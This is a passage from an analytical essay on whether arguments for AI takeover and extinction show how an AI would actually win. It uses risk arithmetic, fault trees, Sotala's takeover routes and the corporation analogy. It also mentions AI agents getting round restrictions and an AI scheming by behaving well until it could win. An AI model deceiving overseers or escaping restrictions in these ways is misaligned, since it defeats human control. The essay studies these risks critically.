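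Chess players can also see the whole board, but this difference matters less. Computers have beaten professionals at poker, where players can't see one another's cards. Hidden information could help an AI, since we can't see its intentions. But an AI that misjudged what people knew about it might give itself away.

Time is a bigger problem for the analogy. We can know that Stockfish will win without knowing how long the game will last. If every move took months because someone had to build a factory first, the losing side would have years to notice that it was losing. People could also do things that chess forbids, such as switching the opponent off.

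The analogy therefore supports the claim that if an AI were better than all of us together at achieving its goals in the physical world, with the resources it had, it would probably beat us. The charge is that nobody has shown how an AI would reach that position.

### Many routes that share an assumption

Each added detail makes a story less probable, though often more convincing. In an experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Marcus recalls this experiment in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* when he warns that a vivid, conceivable future isn't necessarily likely. His warning applies equally to detailed stories in which everything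 goes well.

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) agrees with critics that the standard story of an AI that escapes and takes over contains "lots of burdensome details". He answers that there are many other routes to disaster, and any one of them would be enough.

The post *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the usual names for the two kinds of reasoning. A conjunctive model requires several conditions to hold together, so the disaster can't be more probable than its least probable condition. In a disjunctive model any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable one. If there are n independent routes and each has probability p, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is

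1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A critic could show that each route is unlikely even though the overall risk is large.

That calculation fails if the routes depend on the same thing. Suppose all ten work only if an AI can quickly acquire its own factories. The chance of this is 20%, and each route then has a 5% chance of success. The total is 20% of 40%, or 8%, and inventing more routes can never raise it above 20%. Finding routes that don't need factories helps much more:

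| Routes | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 10 independent routes at 5% each | 40% |
| 10 routes that all need the factories | 8% |
| 100 routes that all need the factories | 20% |
| 10 routes, 3 of which don't need the factories | 19% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the charge can be powerful. Many scenarios share the assumption being challenged, so one good argument against it can weaken them all.

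Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, make such assumptions visible with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how failures combine to cause an accident. In their model, a catastrophe requires all of six conditions:

- An AI can improve itself until it becomes a superintelligence.
- Someone builds an AI that is able to start this process.
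- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

There are many ways to meet some of these conditions. For example, several kinds of project could build the first AI. But evidence that self-improvement can't lead to superintelligence would rule out every route in the model.

Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the conditions because many are highly uncertain. If each had an 80% chance, the chance of all of them holding would be 26%, and if each had a 50% chance, it would be under 2%. Sceptics shouldn't rely too heavily on this sort of multiplication, because almost anything can look unlikely if it is divided into enough steps. Each probability also has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. An AI that had already escaped every attempt to contain it, for example, would probably be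 hard to deter.

MIRI applies the argument from many routes to the AI's own plans, saying that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to work. These attempts wouldn't be independent either, since they would all rely on the same AI's abilities, and a public failure of one would alert people to the rest.

Sotala has a better defence, because some of his routes don't need a superintelligence. In one, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI until they depend on it. In another, many weaker AIs each gamble on an early attack because they fear a rival will move first. A third begins with a company whose AI adviser has never been wrong, so nobody risks their job by ignoring it. An AI might need only what he calls a crucial capability, such as skill at manipulation, hacking or biological warfare.

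Slow experiments wouldn't block all of these routes. Luuk finds that they block a rapid takeover that depends on inventing new physical technology. They offer much less protection if the AI can do everything through computers, or if someone has already built the means of catastrophe and guards it badly.

Some of Sotala's scenarios, however, end in disasters smaller than extinction. He includes any AI advantage that threatens serious worldwide damage and ten million or more deaths. Such scenarios are a good reason to worry, but someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction can accept them without changing their mind. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) doesn't clearly separate serious harm from extinction. It rejects the objection that an AI apocalypse requires a long series of ifs, partly on the grounds that AI is already harmful, but present harm doesn't make any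 particular step towards extinction more likely.

### Too complicated for a simple model

Another possible excuse for the missing steps is that any model simple enough to study would leave out what makes the danger real. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which Alice says her rocket will land on the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model doesn't have to be perfect to settle their argument, but it must include the Moon's motion.

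They then list what a model would need to test the argument that a powerful AI with a faulty goal would kill everyone. It can't label the AI's options "help" and "harm", because part of the argument is that such things are hard to define. The AI must be able to take apart almost anything, and human extinction must be possible. The AI also needs at least one way round its restrictions, such as manipulating people, copying itself, tampering with whatever restrains it, or using something its designers didn't foresee. Finally, the model's makers must have tried to make it realistic. Kovarik and colleagues note that chess is a good model of chess but not of a war between two medieval kingdoms.

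To prove anything rigorously, experts would also have to find a nearly perfect strategy for each goal and show that it was nearly perfect. They can do this for some versions of poker but not for anything as complicated as the real world. The most direct experiment might kill everyone, and the others usually involve building more powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that if the danger is real, scientists might not be able to detect it with existing methods.

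If science could not assess the risk of extinction from AI, that would undermine confident warnings as much as confident reassurance. MIRI's research leaders, for example, put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in. Kovarik and colleagues note that simple stories about machines like the paperclip maximiser usually treat the machine's goal as if it existed outside the world, where the machine couldn't tamper with it. Such a story can still serve as a model, but it must then include one of the other ways a machine could get round restrictions.

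Science can test much of the charge. The difficulty that Kovarik and colleagues raise concerns an AI that can pursue its goal without limit. They assume such an AI so that they don't have to predict what real ones could do, which is what the charge is about. Freitas could calculate gray goo's heat output without a model of human values, and Epoch AI could find out how many precision gearboxes the world makes. Kovarik and colleagues hope that researchers can split the larger question into parts that simpler models can handle.

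Garfinkel suggests another kind of test. If AI improves gradually, people should see small versions of the problem before catastrophic ones. They have now seen some, as agents at Anthropic and OpenAI have got round restrictions and broken into real systems. MIRI replies that we can't learn much about an AI that could take over by watching one that couldn't, because even a moderately intelligent scheming AI would behave well until it had a chance of winning.

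In the discussion of *The Problem*, a commenter answered that anyone who points to a difference between the test and the real situation has to explain why it matters, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The possibility of deception is a good explanation when the question is what an AI wants, but it is no reason to doubt measurements of physical limits, because steel takes as much energy to make after an AI becomes able to take over as before.

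### Who has to prove what

Grace replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the standard argument to see whether it proves too much. Corporations pursue goals that don't quite match ours, can do far more than any individual, and seek power. If those traits were enough to take control of the future from humanity, corporations should already have done so. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to kill everyone.

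A defender can answer that corporations consist of people, can't copy themselves in an hour and don't think thousands of times faster than their staff. These are good answers, but they are also claims about how an AI would win, so we have to ask how much each advantage would help. Many of the other gaps on Grace's list also concern unknown quantities, such as how fast AI would improve itself and how much easier it would be for an AI than for a person to take over the world. To show why difficulty matters, she writes that controlling the universe might help her find romance, but is so hard that the plan is laughable. She concludes that it is reasonable to worry about AI, but doesn't see how anyone could think catastrophe "overwhelmingly likely".

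Extreme stakes can justify action without high confidence. Barrett and Baum say that people should take superintelligence seriously even if there is only a small chance of it. MIRI goes much further, saying that nobody should build a superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it won't destroy us. Thorstad, by contrast, puts the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion.

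The physicists who studied whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere set a useful precedent. Their colleagues wanted to set off the bomb, so the physicists took on the burden of showing that it was safe. It seems reasonable to expect the same of companies that want to build a superintelligence, though they would find it much harder because they have no equations for its behaviour.

A simple rule shows what high stakes can and can't do. A precaution is worth taking if

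r × L > C,

where r is how much it reduces the probability of disaster, L is how bad the disaster would be and C is the cost of the precaution. If the disaster is a thousand times as bad as the precaution, a reduction of more than a tenth of a percentage point is enough. A larger L lowers the amount of evidence we need before acting, but it doesn't make the disaster any more probable.

The prospect of an enormous loss doesn't always settle what we should do. In 2003 Bostrom advised building superintelligence as soon as we safely could because he feared nanotechnology, whereas MIRI wants everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence because it fears superintelligence itself. To choose between them, we need to know how likely each disaster is, which depends partly on whether anyone could build the machines. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are right that we shouldn't ignore something just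 because we don't understand it, but our lack of understanding doesn't justify fearing one disaster more than another.

Garfinkel thinks the evidence should be in proportion to the demand. He supported more work on AI safety because there were plausible ways to help and few people were trying. He was less comfortable with people spending millions of dollars and changing careers because of arguments that had received so little scrutiny. A worldwide ban is a much bigger demand. Its supporters can fairly reply that an unnecessary ban can be lifted but extinction is permanent, though the deaths of people waiting for a cure would be permanent too.

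The missing steps also matter for choosing precautions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, finds existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk hard to use directly for deciding which protections should come first or how much risk to accept. People who want to stop the development of superintelligence don't need to know which route is most dangerous, because an effective ban would block every route that requires superintelligence. But anyone who wants development to continue under safeguards has to know what to guard. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests, but that won't stop an AI building an army of robots. *Understanding AI* suggests keeping people firmly in control of physical resources, which would work only against an AI that couldn't persuade them to hand those resources over.
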